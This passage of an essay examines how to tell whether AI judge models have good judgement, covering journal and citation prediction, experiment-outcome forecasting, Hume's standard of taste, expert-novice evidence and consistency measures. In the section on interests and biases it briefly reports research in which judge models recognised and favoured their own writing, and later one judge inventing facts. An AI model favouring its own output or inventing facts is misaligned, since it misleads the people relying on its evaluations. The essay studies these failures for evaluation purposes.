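| Four models fine-tuned on earlier articles | 55.0–59.2% |

The 31.1% understates how well the leading models can tell strong ideas from weak ones, largely because of how they used the rating scale. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 87% of the pitches the same rating, and six of the eleven models never rated anything "limited". When asked which of two pitches had ended up in the better journal, three of the leading models were right 74% to 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 84% after. So fine-tuning seems to have taught models more about where journals set their cutoffs than about which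 ideas are better.

Gong and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models weren't just using surface cues, because the same models were close to chance before fine-tuning. The paired comparisons weaken this argument. A model that ranks 76% of pairs correctly has plenty of information about where an article will end up, even if it can't place single pitches on a four-point scale. That information could come from the quality of the idea or from a surface cue such as a fashionable topic.

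The fine-tuned models beat the experts at predicting other editors' decisions, but this doesn't show that they were better at judging ideas. The models had learned from 4,479 examples of where pitched studies were published. Those editors had also seen the methods and results, which the pitches left out. If a good idea led to a botched study that ended up in a minor journal, an expert who recognised the good idea would have been marked wrong.

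The journals' standards also changed. A model fine-tuned on articles from 2015 to 2020 got 46.7% of the recent pitches right, compared with 58.3% for the same model fine-tuned on newer articles. The model trained on older articles also rated about 50% more pitches exceptional than it should have. Gong and colleagues suggest that competition for the top journals had increased. An idea can therefore drop a tier without getting any worse. They call a journal's standing a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of merit, and warn that models may inherit journals' bias towards incremental research.

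### Who cites it

Citations come from many more people than journal decisions do. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and about the same date. They used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the paper with more citations after reasoning about the titles and abstracts. The prompt is explicitly about citation counts, so the training rewards predicting citations, which leaves open whether the models also learned to recognise good research.

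The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, one of the models trained for the paper. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training data ended | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
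| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in the news and on social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model also improved on pairs linked to the same academic and pairs about very similar topics, so it learned more than which research groups or subjects attract citations. It improved on papers from 2025 and in other fields too, which shows that it learned something general.

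That general thing could be quality, or it could be what makes a paper appealing, since reviewers, citing authors and people on social media may all like the same features. The improvement in predicting online attention, shown in the last row of the table, counts against quality because it is what one would expect of a model that had learned what catches people's eye. One example of the model's reasoning ranks a paper on an optimisation method above one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation methods stay useful while data pipelines change quickly. That is a reason to think the work is more valuable, but the reasoning also includes "citation momentum", which concerns only how much other people will cite the paper.

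Tong and colleagues defend the use of citations by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who thought a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Researchers who cite a method have often tried to use it, and combining thousands of their choices should average out much of the noise. But *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists cite work mainly because it will help persuade their own readers, rather than because it is valid.

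Replication studies, which repeat an experiment to see whether the finding holds up, allow a more direct check. *Pandora's Box* describes an analysis of three large replication projects covering psychology, economics and general science journals. The findings that failed to replicate had been cited more than the ones that held up. Yet experts in these fields predicted the replication results well, so at least some researchers could tell shaky findings from sound ones when asked.

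Researchers are also slow to stop citing findings that fail to replicate. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate, and estimated that the published failure reduced citations by an average of only 14% over 14 years. Citations may track reproducibility better in other fields. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that papers from 2013 to 2020 had 3.4 more citations on average if other people could reproduce their models. Perhaps researchers notice problems sooner when they have to run somebody else's model.

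The failed replications would make good conflict items. A developer could pair a finding that replicated with a more cited one that didn't, remove anything that reveals the replication results, and ask a citation-trained model which is more likely to be true. A model that only predicts citations would choose the one that failed to replicate, and the developer could identify the error without using ratings.

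### What researchers do next

The papers a field later publishes also reflect its taste, but a project that doesn't work at all is unlikely to be published. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026 in the same four areas of computer science. A judge model checked whether a proposal and a paper shared, for example, a problem, an approach or a research plan, and rarer kinds of overlap counted for more.

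Researchers' ideas differ too, so Zhong and colleagues measured how well the 2026 papers matched each other as a human baseline. The models reached 26% of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They came closer on problems than on solutions. In the field of machine learning systems, when Llama 4 Scout chose its own topic, its proposals matched the problem of 7% of the human papers but the approach of less than 1%. The figures for the human papers were 28% and 4%. Most of the six models are small or inexpensive, so stronger ones might come closer.

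A model with better judgement than the field would also match it badly, at least at first. To see whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. These are the average scores out of 100:

| | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39 | 66 | 54 |
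| Proposals that matched no paper | 38 | 61 | 47 |
| Papers that matched a proposal | 50 | 74 | 69 |
| Papers that matched no proposal | 49 | 76 | 72 |

The proposals that matched no paper did worst in every column. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. That is probably true of the typical proposal, and it is evidence against treating a model's unusual choices as a sign of superior taste. But the overall ratings differ by only about one point, and an average over 48 proposals could hide one or two excellent ones.

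The reviewers were also predicting success, because nobody carried out the proposals. If a field has wrongly neglected an idea, reviewers from that field are likely to expect it to fail. The review was less blind than intended, since the reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers.

Comparing the models with each other suggests the opposite. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating (22.5), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest and got the highest (46.9). Vague wording may partly explain this, since a vague proposal overlaps with more papers. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) raises the same concern about its own matching. Whatever the reason, how closely a model follows the field is a poor guide to the quality of its ideas, even as judged by people in the field.

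### Which idea works

The result of an experiment doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked models which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with a system that searches for related papers. A prediction counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the two ideas were shown in reverse order. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while leading models of the time without fine-tuning did no better than chance.

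Wen and colleagues also asked groups of five experts about 45 of the pairs. The experts' majority was right on 22 and the system on 29. Even a panel of the best-performing expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, got 27. A model that predicted the experts' majority perfectly would also have been right on only 22, so the system must have been using something other than their opinion. With so few pairs, though, luck could account for a good part of the gap between the system and the majority.

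Outcomes can also identify cases where the right answer differs from the one evaluators would prefer, even if nobody has noticed the evaluators' mistake. Wen and colleagues report that experts were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work. The system was right on 73.8% of the pairs in which the less mathematical idea had won, only a little below its 79.7% when the more mathematical one had won.

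Taste can still affect the test through the choice of data. The pairs come from published papers, where the new method a paper proposes usually wins, so a model might learn to recognise the new method instead of the better one. Wen and colleagues checked this and found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and it was right on 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

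*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After fine-tuning on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, the model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning.

More recent models can do this without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models to predict the new score after each change. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate. It was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions correlated at 0.7 with the actual changes. Under a simple statistical model, somebody who always chose Claude's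 top-ranked idea would get about 70% of the improvement that the best idea offers. Half of the changes were deliberate attempts to make the score worse, which may have made some predictions easier.

Two further checks make these results more convincing. When two different models carried out the same 66 ideas, 58 of the results were nearly the same, so the outcomes mostly reflect the idea and not the skill of the model that wrote the code. The models also showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. However, they all underestimated large effects. When an effect was twice the typical size for its task, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 times the typical size.

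Predicting whether an experiment will work is different from judging whether it is worth doing. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 experiments, forecast whether each would reach a threshold, and rank them. A separate program then attempted all of them. The forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but there was no clear evidence that choosing the experiment a model ranked first was better than choosing the one it wrote first. This second test still relied on ratings, because it compared the rankings with three other models' opinions about which experiments were most valuable.

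### Choosing experiments on a budget

Research usually takes a series of choices, each made in light of the last result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model makes such choices on eight unpublished AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model being tested, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A second model, the Coder, writes and runs all the code. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, so a model can't do well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

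Twenty-four human experts worked with the same Coder and the same budget, and the best human attempt on each problem is the standard. The score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees, so predicting what an expert would approve of earns nothing in itself. Jaffe and Sherburn then compare how much computing time each side needed:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{hours the model needs to reach the same score}}.$$

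The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model had reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert had reached after 10, it is 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, it doubled every 14 months. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends may differ because progress on a problem slows near the end, so a slightly better researcher can pass the expert's score many hours earlier without finishing far ahead.

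This is much stronger evidence of good judgement than a match with somebody's ratings, but it covers a particular kind of judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. The models were choosing and combining known methods more efficiently, but they were worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

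The Researcher also normally gets a reliable score after every experiment, which working scientists often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn hid how the score worked on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts never faced the harder version. But the drops suggest that part of the models' success comes from having a good measure of progress. Someone also had to decide that these eight problems were worth solving, which the benchmark doesn't test.

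### How far outcomes reach

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) measures a model's foresight by following two options to the end and checking whether the model picked the one that turned out better. A machine-learning experiment can give a result within hours, but other kinds of quality take longer to show. In the paper's example, a clean piece of code and a hasty one pass the same tests today, and the clean one's advantage appears only when somebody has to change it. For a scientific theory or a public policy, the comparison could take decades, and usually only one of the options gets tried.

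Many testable claims are never tested. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* looked for replications of 89 influential medical studies and found suitable ones for only 24. If researchers mostly test claims that seem important or doubtful, then their judgement largely determines which outcomes are available. Some results are also impossible to predict. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of experiments in the natural sciences, therefore asks models and experts both to predict each result and to rate how predictable it is.

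Even a clear outcome may test something other than the quality in question. The council's experiment shows that the streetlight essay's thesis is false, but an essay can argue badly for a true thesis, or argue well for one that turns out to be false. A single result therefore says little about whether the essay deserved a 4. Over many essays, well-supported claims should come true more often. Suppose they do so 70% of the time, and poorly supported claims 50% of the time. With $n$ essays of each kind, the difference between the two success rates would typically vary by chance by about

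$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

The expected difference of 20 points is twice this amount when $n$ is 46, so the magazine would have to wait for the results of 92 essays before it had reasonable evidence that a model could tell the two kinds apart. It would need many more to show that the model did this better than the editor.

Conceptual questions may never produce an outcome to test a judgement against. No experiment will show whether a critique of utilitarianism deserves a score of 0.7. A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether its premises are plausible. A poem's beauty shows only in how people respond to it, so a test of the poem a century from now would still depend on readers' responses.

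A model that judges well on questions with measurable results may not judge well on questions without them. Even among questions with results, the evidence that good judgement transfers is mixed. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the actual changes accounted for 81% of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's predictions on one machine-learning task, but only 2% on another, a leaf-classification task. Each task had at most 36 ideas, so some of that difference is due to chance. Transfer to judging a philosophical argument may be harder still, because the two tasks are far more similar to each other than to that.

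## By what signs can better judgement be recognised?

Most people think some judges of poems and arguments are better than others, even where no experiment can settle how good the work is. A magazine with two judge models has to choose between them. The signs of better judgement depend on what the judge is supposed to get right.

### Better by what standard?

Perhaps an essay has a certain quality regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and a better verdict is one that comes closer to that quality. This fits the streetlight essay, whose table would undercut its thesis even if every reader missed it. The idea is harder to accept for a poem, but Prewitt argues that being unable to measure a value doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. People can't look directly at their own backs, but someone standing elsewhere can.

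The editor can also be wrong by her own standards. If she saw the table, she would lower her 9, so a 4 is closer to what she would conclude on reflection. This standard requires no facts about quality beyond what she cares about, and the developer can often test it by showing her what she missed. However, her conclusions might depend on what she reads while reflecting. She might settle on different marks after a month of reading defences of plain prose than after a month of reading defences of ornate prose.

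A better verdict might instead be one closer to the joint verdict of qualified critics, as Hume proposed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). This standard would correct quirks that the editor's own reflection would not, such as her conviction that a serious essay never uses the first person. It also allows some tastes to be better than others without treating beauty as a property of the poem.

Sometimes the only thing to get right is one person's taste. If the editor wants a novel for her holiday, predicting what she will enjoy is the right aim, and a model that followed the critics would serve her worse. Pooling people's ratings can even produce a verdict that suits nobody. If half of all readers would give a book full of puns a 9 and the other half a 1, its average is 5. Hume accepted that some preferences are a matter of personal taste. He thought people choose a favourite author as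 they choose a friend, and that a reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

A single essay can raise all of these questions. Whether the table undercuts the thesis is a matter of fact. How many points the flaw should cost seems to depend on the editor's considered standards, or on what experienced critics would say. Whether the opening joke is funny may be up to her. A mark out of 10 combines all three, and a model could easily be better than the editor at reading tables and worse at knowing which jokes she likes. The developer has to decide what the mark should measure before asking whether the model is a better judge than the editor.

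### Hume's true judges

Hume thought that beauty is a feeling in the person who perceives it, but he didn't think anyone really believes that all tastes are equally good. Calling the minor poet John Ogilby the equal of Milton would seem as wrong as calling a molehill as high as a mountain. He argued that few people are in a fit state to judge, and that those who are share five marks. The table gives his account of what goes wrong without each mark, and a possible way to test a judge model for it.

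| Mark | A critic who lacks it | A possible test for a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Notices only the obvious qualities | Plant smaller and smaller flaws in good essays |
| Practice | Gives confused and hesitant verdicts | Compare its verdicts on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of writing |
| Comparison | Admires frivolous beauties | See whether it still admires a mediocre essay next to an excellent one |
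| Freedom from prejudice | Lets personal circumstances distort the verdict | Change the author's name |
| Good sense | Misses the design and the reasoning | Ask what the table means for the argument |

A language model has read far more than any critic, which may give it practice and comparison, but these don't guarantee good judgement. The editor has plenty of both and still skips tables. Of the qualities Hume lists, she mainly lacks good sense. He held that every composition, even a poem, is a chain of reasoning, and that a critic should judge how well it serves its purpose. He also warned that florid beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal, which is one reason he wanted critics to read an important work more than once.

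Hume's account of prejudice complicates the tests that change who asks for a rating. An orator addresses a particular audience, and Hume thought a critic from another country or century should judge the speech from that audience's position. A judge model may therefore be right to mark a speech differently depending on whether the speaker wrote it for farmers or for lawyers. But the model is prejudiced if the mark depends on whether a farmer or a lawyer asked for the rating.

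To explain delicacy, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen tasted wine from a cask that was supposed to be excellent. Both thought it was good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. People ridiculed them both until somebody emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The kinsmen would have done badly on an agreement score, since they disagreed with everyone else and named different faults from each other. Finding the key showed they were right because each had named a specific fault that might not have been there. It would have proved much less if they had only called the wine a little disappointing. A judge model can also show good judgement by making specific claims that can be checked. It is hard to check whether the streetlight essay deserves a 4, but it takes a minute to check whether burglaries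 also fell by 25% in a town without the lights.

The key shows that the kinsmen could detect iron and leather, but not that iron and leather make wine worse, since somebody might enjoy the taste. Similarly, finding a real flaw in an essay doesn't settle how much the flaw matters.

Most judgements can't be confirmed the way the kinsmen's was, by emptying the cask and finding a key. Hume said that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied it, but harder to prove to bystanders. In such cases, he proposed appealing to a principle that the other person already accepts. Suppose the editor won't lower the 9 she gave the streetlight essay. A colleague could describe a new toothpaste to her. Colds became rarer after it went on sale, but they declined just as much in places where nobody sold it. The colleague asks whether she would conclude that the toothpaste prevents colds,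 and she says no. The colleague then points out that the essay makes the same argument. Unless she can find a relevant difference, she has to admit that she missed something.

This method works without an experiment, so it can help with conceptual questions. But it requires two people to agree that the cases are alike, which is often what they dispute. Cooper and the other experts disagreed in this way about the critique that compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs.

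### Who picks the critics?

Hume asked how anyone could tell true critics from pretenders, and admitted that the question was embarrassing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes the main objection. If the best art is whatever true critics endorse, and people identify true critics by their endorsement of the best art, the definition is circular. A developer can make the same mistake by choosing the editor because she likes good essays and then defining good essays as the ones she likes.

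Peter Kivy's reading of Hume avoids the circle by identifying critics by the five marks instead of their verdicts. But this leads to a regress, because someone still has to judge whether a critic's responses are delicate enough, or whether the critic has made the right comparisons. Hume replied that these are questions of fact. It may be hard to establish whether a person has good sense and no prejudice, but people can argue about it with evidence, as they do about other disputed facts.

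That reply works better for some marks than for others. A developer can measure delicacy by planting flaws in essays, and can detect prejudice by changing the author's name, without anyone having to say which essays are best. But choosing the right comparisons seems to require taste. The regress therefore doesn't make the marks useless, but a developer who uses them still relies on somebody's judgement at some point.

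The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses another reply, that the standard is the agreement of qualified judges across many periods and cultures. Homer pleased readers in Athens two thousand years before Hume, and still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's time. Fashions and friendships that distort opinion in one century are unlikely to do so in all of them. But the test is slow, and people can be wrong about its result. Hume thought Joseph Addison so much better than John Bunyan that it was absurd to call them equals, but many readers today would put Bunyan first.

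Even true critics will sometimes disagree. Hume allowed for harmless differences in temperament and in the customs of a time and place, which give no reason to prefer one verdict to another. Commentators dispute whether he meant real critics, who keep such preferences, or ideal ones, who would always agree. If he meant real critics, the joint verdict on an essay may be a range, such as 6 to 8, and a judge model shouldn't lose points for any score within that range.

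### What a novice can go on

Suppose the magazine's owner can't judge essays, and knows only that the editor gives an essay a 9 and the model gives it a 4. Goldman considers a novice in this position, who hears two experts disagree and has no opinions of their own to rely on. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

The owner can listen to the arguments on each side. Sometimes a novice can follow an argument well enough to accept its conclusion directly. The table about the next town is simple enough for that. When the argument is too technical, Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing much. They are weaker still in a language model, which can answer quickly and smoothly on any subject.

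Other experts may take a side, but their agreement helps only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong, as Goldman's argument about followers shows. He adds that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists just because they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. Similarly, the owner shouldn't be much more confident if five more language models also give a 4, since they have learned from much of the same text.

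Credentials and other people's appraisals are the third kind of evidence. A judge model's credential might be a high score on a benchmark such as LMCA. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because an institution certifies students when they have mastered its methods and accept what it regards as the basic facts. A benchmark score likewise shows that the model agrees with the reference rater, so it is only as good as the reason for trusting that person.

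Goldman's next kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. He cites an analysis of cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model isn't paid, but its training rewarded some answers over others, so the owner should find out who gave the rewards and what for. The owner should also ask whether the model is rating its own work. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which judge models recognised and favoured their own writing.

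An expert with no such interest may still be biased. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Goldman worries most about a bias shared across a whole field, because a novice who seeks a second opinion will usually find the same bias.

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. Checking old answers seems to take the expertise that the novice lacks, but Goldman points out that a question can become easy to answer with time. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Outcome tests give judge models a record of this kind, but it isn't clear what could give them one for moral or aesthetic questions.

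### Forecasters and moral experts

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, has argued that moral expertise lacks the independent check that weather forecasting has. Someone who knows no meteorology can still compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather. If it rains on about 80 of the 100 days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain, her forecasts deserve some trust. To score a moral expert's record, people would have to know which of the expert's answers were right, and that is what they disagree about. If they use their own moral views as the answer key, they will give the highest score to whichever expert agrees with them most.

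McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents doubts about moral experts as a problem for moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever people think. If there are moral facts, deferring to an expert about them should be as normal as deferring to one about the weather, yet most people find moral deference odd. We also have no independent way to check moral judgements, as we can check a forecast against the weather, and this is just as much of a problem for someone who wants to know whether a model judges moral arguments well.

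*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes instead that deferring on a moral question seems suspicious for the same reason as deferring to someone no better informed than oneself. If so, moral questions needn't be special, and deference would make sense given good evidence that someone judged better. This removes some of the pressure on realists, but it doesn't explain where that evidence would come from.

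Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, challenges McGrath's claim that people can't regard their own moral judgement as more credible than that of people who disagree with them. It seems possible to recognise such an advantage without first settling the moral question. For instance, in a dispute about whether factory farming is wrong, someone who knows how the farms operate, has no money at stake and avoids contradictions is better placed to judge than a farm owner who has never looked into it.

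Such advantages can't always settle who has better judgement, because people with different moral theories look for different ones. The philosopher Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian, for example, might look for someone who can predict how an action will affect everyone's welfare, while someone who thinks morality is about honouring commitments to other people might consider that skill irrelevant.

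History doesn't provide an independent check on moral judgement, because people assess past views by present ones. Those who condemned slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it now seem to have been excellent moral judges because people today agree with them. The key in the cask, by contrast, was iron no matter what anyone thought of the wine. Anyone confident that slavery is wrong can fairly count the abolitionists' stance as a sign of good judgement, but it offers no evidence to someone who doubts the present view.

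The problem is less severe for arguments than for conclusions. A reader can check whether a critique of utilitarianism misstates the theory or relies on an invalid step, even without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. Cooper and colleagues give this as a reason for building LMCA around arguments. Such checks don't settle the harder question of how much force an objection has once everyone agrees that it contains no mistakes.

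### Signs that need no right answers

A good judge should at least tell different things apart and give the same thing the same mark twice. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau combined these two requirements in a ratio, building on a suggestion by the statistician William Cochran. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio divides discrimination, which is how much a judge's marks differ between works, by inconsistency, which is how much they differ when the judge marks the same work again. If there are $n$ works and the judge marks each of them $r$ times, it is

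$$\text{CWS} = \frac{r \sum_i (m_i - m)^2 / (n - 1)}{\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - m_i)^2 / \big(n(r - 1)\big)},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the judge's $j$th mark for work $i$, $m_i$ is the average mark for that work, and $m$ is the average of all the marks. The table shows four invented judges who mark three essays twice each.

| Judge | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
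|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole scale | 9, 7 | 6, 4 | 3, 1 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Stays near the middle | 6, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gives everything a 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Counts the words | 8, 8 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 18 | 0 | no upper limit |

For the judge who uses the whole scale, the essays' averages are 8, 5 and 2, so discrimination is $2 \times (9 + 0 + 9)/2 = 18$. Each of the six marks is one point from its essay's average, so inconsistency is $6/3 = 2$. The judge who stays near the middle is steadier but has a much lower ratio of discrimination to inconsistency, because the essays' marks hardly differ. The ratio therefore has an advantage over measuring repeatability alone, which would favour the judge who gives everything a 7.

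As the word counter shows, a judge can get a high ratio by telling essays apart by any feature, and even bias can raise it. The editor's ratings had a variance of 1 from quality, 0.25 from her bias towards fine prose and 0.5 from noise. If she marked every essay twice, her ratio would be roughly $(0.5 + 2 \times 1.25)/0.5 = 6$. If she lost the bias but stayed just as noisy, it would fall to $(0.5 + 2 \times 1)/0.5 = 5$. Her bias raises the ratio because it reliably separates elegant essays from clumsy ones. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust a judge, but a high one isn't enough to show good judgement.

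The ratio also needs adjusting for language models. A model that always picks its most likely answer gives an essay the same mark every time it gets the same prompt, so its inconsistency is zero. The developer would have to reword the prompt or change the layout between ratings to get a useful figure.

ACCoRD, one of the three parts of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, tests whether a model's answers to different questions fit together. For example, one copy of a model estimates the probability of a claim A, and another copy estimates the probability that A and B are both true. The second estimate shouldn't be higher. If a model gives a 30% chance that utilitarianism is right, but a 40% chance that utilitarianism is right and animals' suffering counts equally, it has made a mistake whether or not utilitarianism is right. Cooper and colleagues had models generate nearly 14,000 constraints of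 18 types, all of which concern either probabilities or the order of preferences. The Index uses the 567 that the researchers checked themselves.

They regard a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that one shouldn't, by default, trust its reasoning about them. Consistency is much weaker evidence of good reasoning. A model that answered 50% to both questions about utilitarianism would be consistent, and so would a model with a coherent but false philosophy. The word counter would also rank essays consistently.

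Consistency can still help compare models. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judge models on 650 questions with six answers each. The models compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order. The researchers counted how often swapping the order changed the judgement, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Even the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

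Among 13 models, the more consistent ones also tended to do better on benchmarks with human labels. The correlations were about 0.8 for LLMBar, where the more attractive answer is worse, and just under 0.9 for another benchmark. This may be because more capable models are better at both. If so, consistency will help a developer reject a weak model, but it may not help them choose between two strong ones that differ in taste. People weren't especially consistent. On complex tasks, about a third of their verdicts failed to reverse when the two answers were swapped.

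### Steady judges that match people poorly

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows how inaccurate repeatable scores can be. GPT-2, a small, old model, wrote 300 answers to questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning and other topics. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two small judge models scored each one three times.

| | Same score all three times | Correlation with people's average | Average overrating |
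|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 10 points |

Llama's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's but less accurate. On mathematics, Llama's scores had almost no correlation with people's (0.03), while Qwen's had a correlation of 0.51. The two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either model's did with people's.

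The low correlation with people is unlikely to mean that the people were wrong, because pairs of the nine raters had an average correlation of 0.97 and many of the questions had right answers. The study shows that a judge can repeat its own judgements almost perfectly while getting many of them wrong, though stronger judge models might not fail in this way.

The evidence is less clear for stronger models. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. Three senior law students and three leading models then rated how thorough each step of the analysis was, from 1 to 5.

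The models agreed with one another more than the students did. On a measure where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 and the students 0.09. But each model's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

That conclusion may be too harsh on the models. The students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so their ratings contained little variation for a model to match. As a rough guide, if single raters agree at 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of

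$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23.$$

The square root of this is 0.48, which is about the highest correlation with the students' average that even a perfect judge could expect. GPT-5.5 reached 0.33, roughly 70% of that. The students and the models also agreed about which of three prompts had produced the best analyses. The models may well share a bias, but these ratings are too noisy to show how large it is.

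Tests that need no right answers are most useful for ruling judges out. DeShong and colleagues use them this way to choose a judge for an AI that coaches dental hygiene students. They check for unusable scores, compare the judges with each other and look for favouritism. The last step, a comparison with human experts, hasn't yet been carried out. The early checks found some answers that had been cut short, and a judge that reported invented facts where no other judge did. But the researchers don't treat agreement among the remaining judges as proof of accuracy, since the judges could all share the same bias.

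### Does it matter how the verdict came about?

Two models might both give the streetlight essay a 4, one because it read the table and the other because it gives almost everything a 4. Their verdicts on this essay are equally good, but only the first model is likely to be right about the next one. How a judge reached a verdict is therefore evidence of how reliable the judge is, and of whether a verdict that nobody can check directly is likely to be right.

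Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* reports a related argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks a text is more worth reading if an expert wrote it than if a language model did, even if the words are identical. Readers have limited time and can't check every detail, so they need evidence about how good the evidence is. An expert's choice of words may also reflect things the expert noticed unconsciously.

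The argument assumes that human experts think better than language models, which one commenter disputed. Others asked how much authorship matters once there is better evidence. Dale Miller replied that if *Ethics*, a leading journal, has published a paper, it hardly matters who wrote it. Another commenter answered that published papers vary a lot, and that the author has usually thought about the topic much longer than the reviewers have. Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth reading if an AI had found it. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without trusting whoever produced it, but nobody can check a rating of a poem that way, so it matters more who or what produced the rating.

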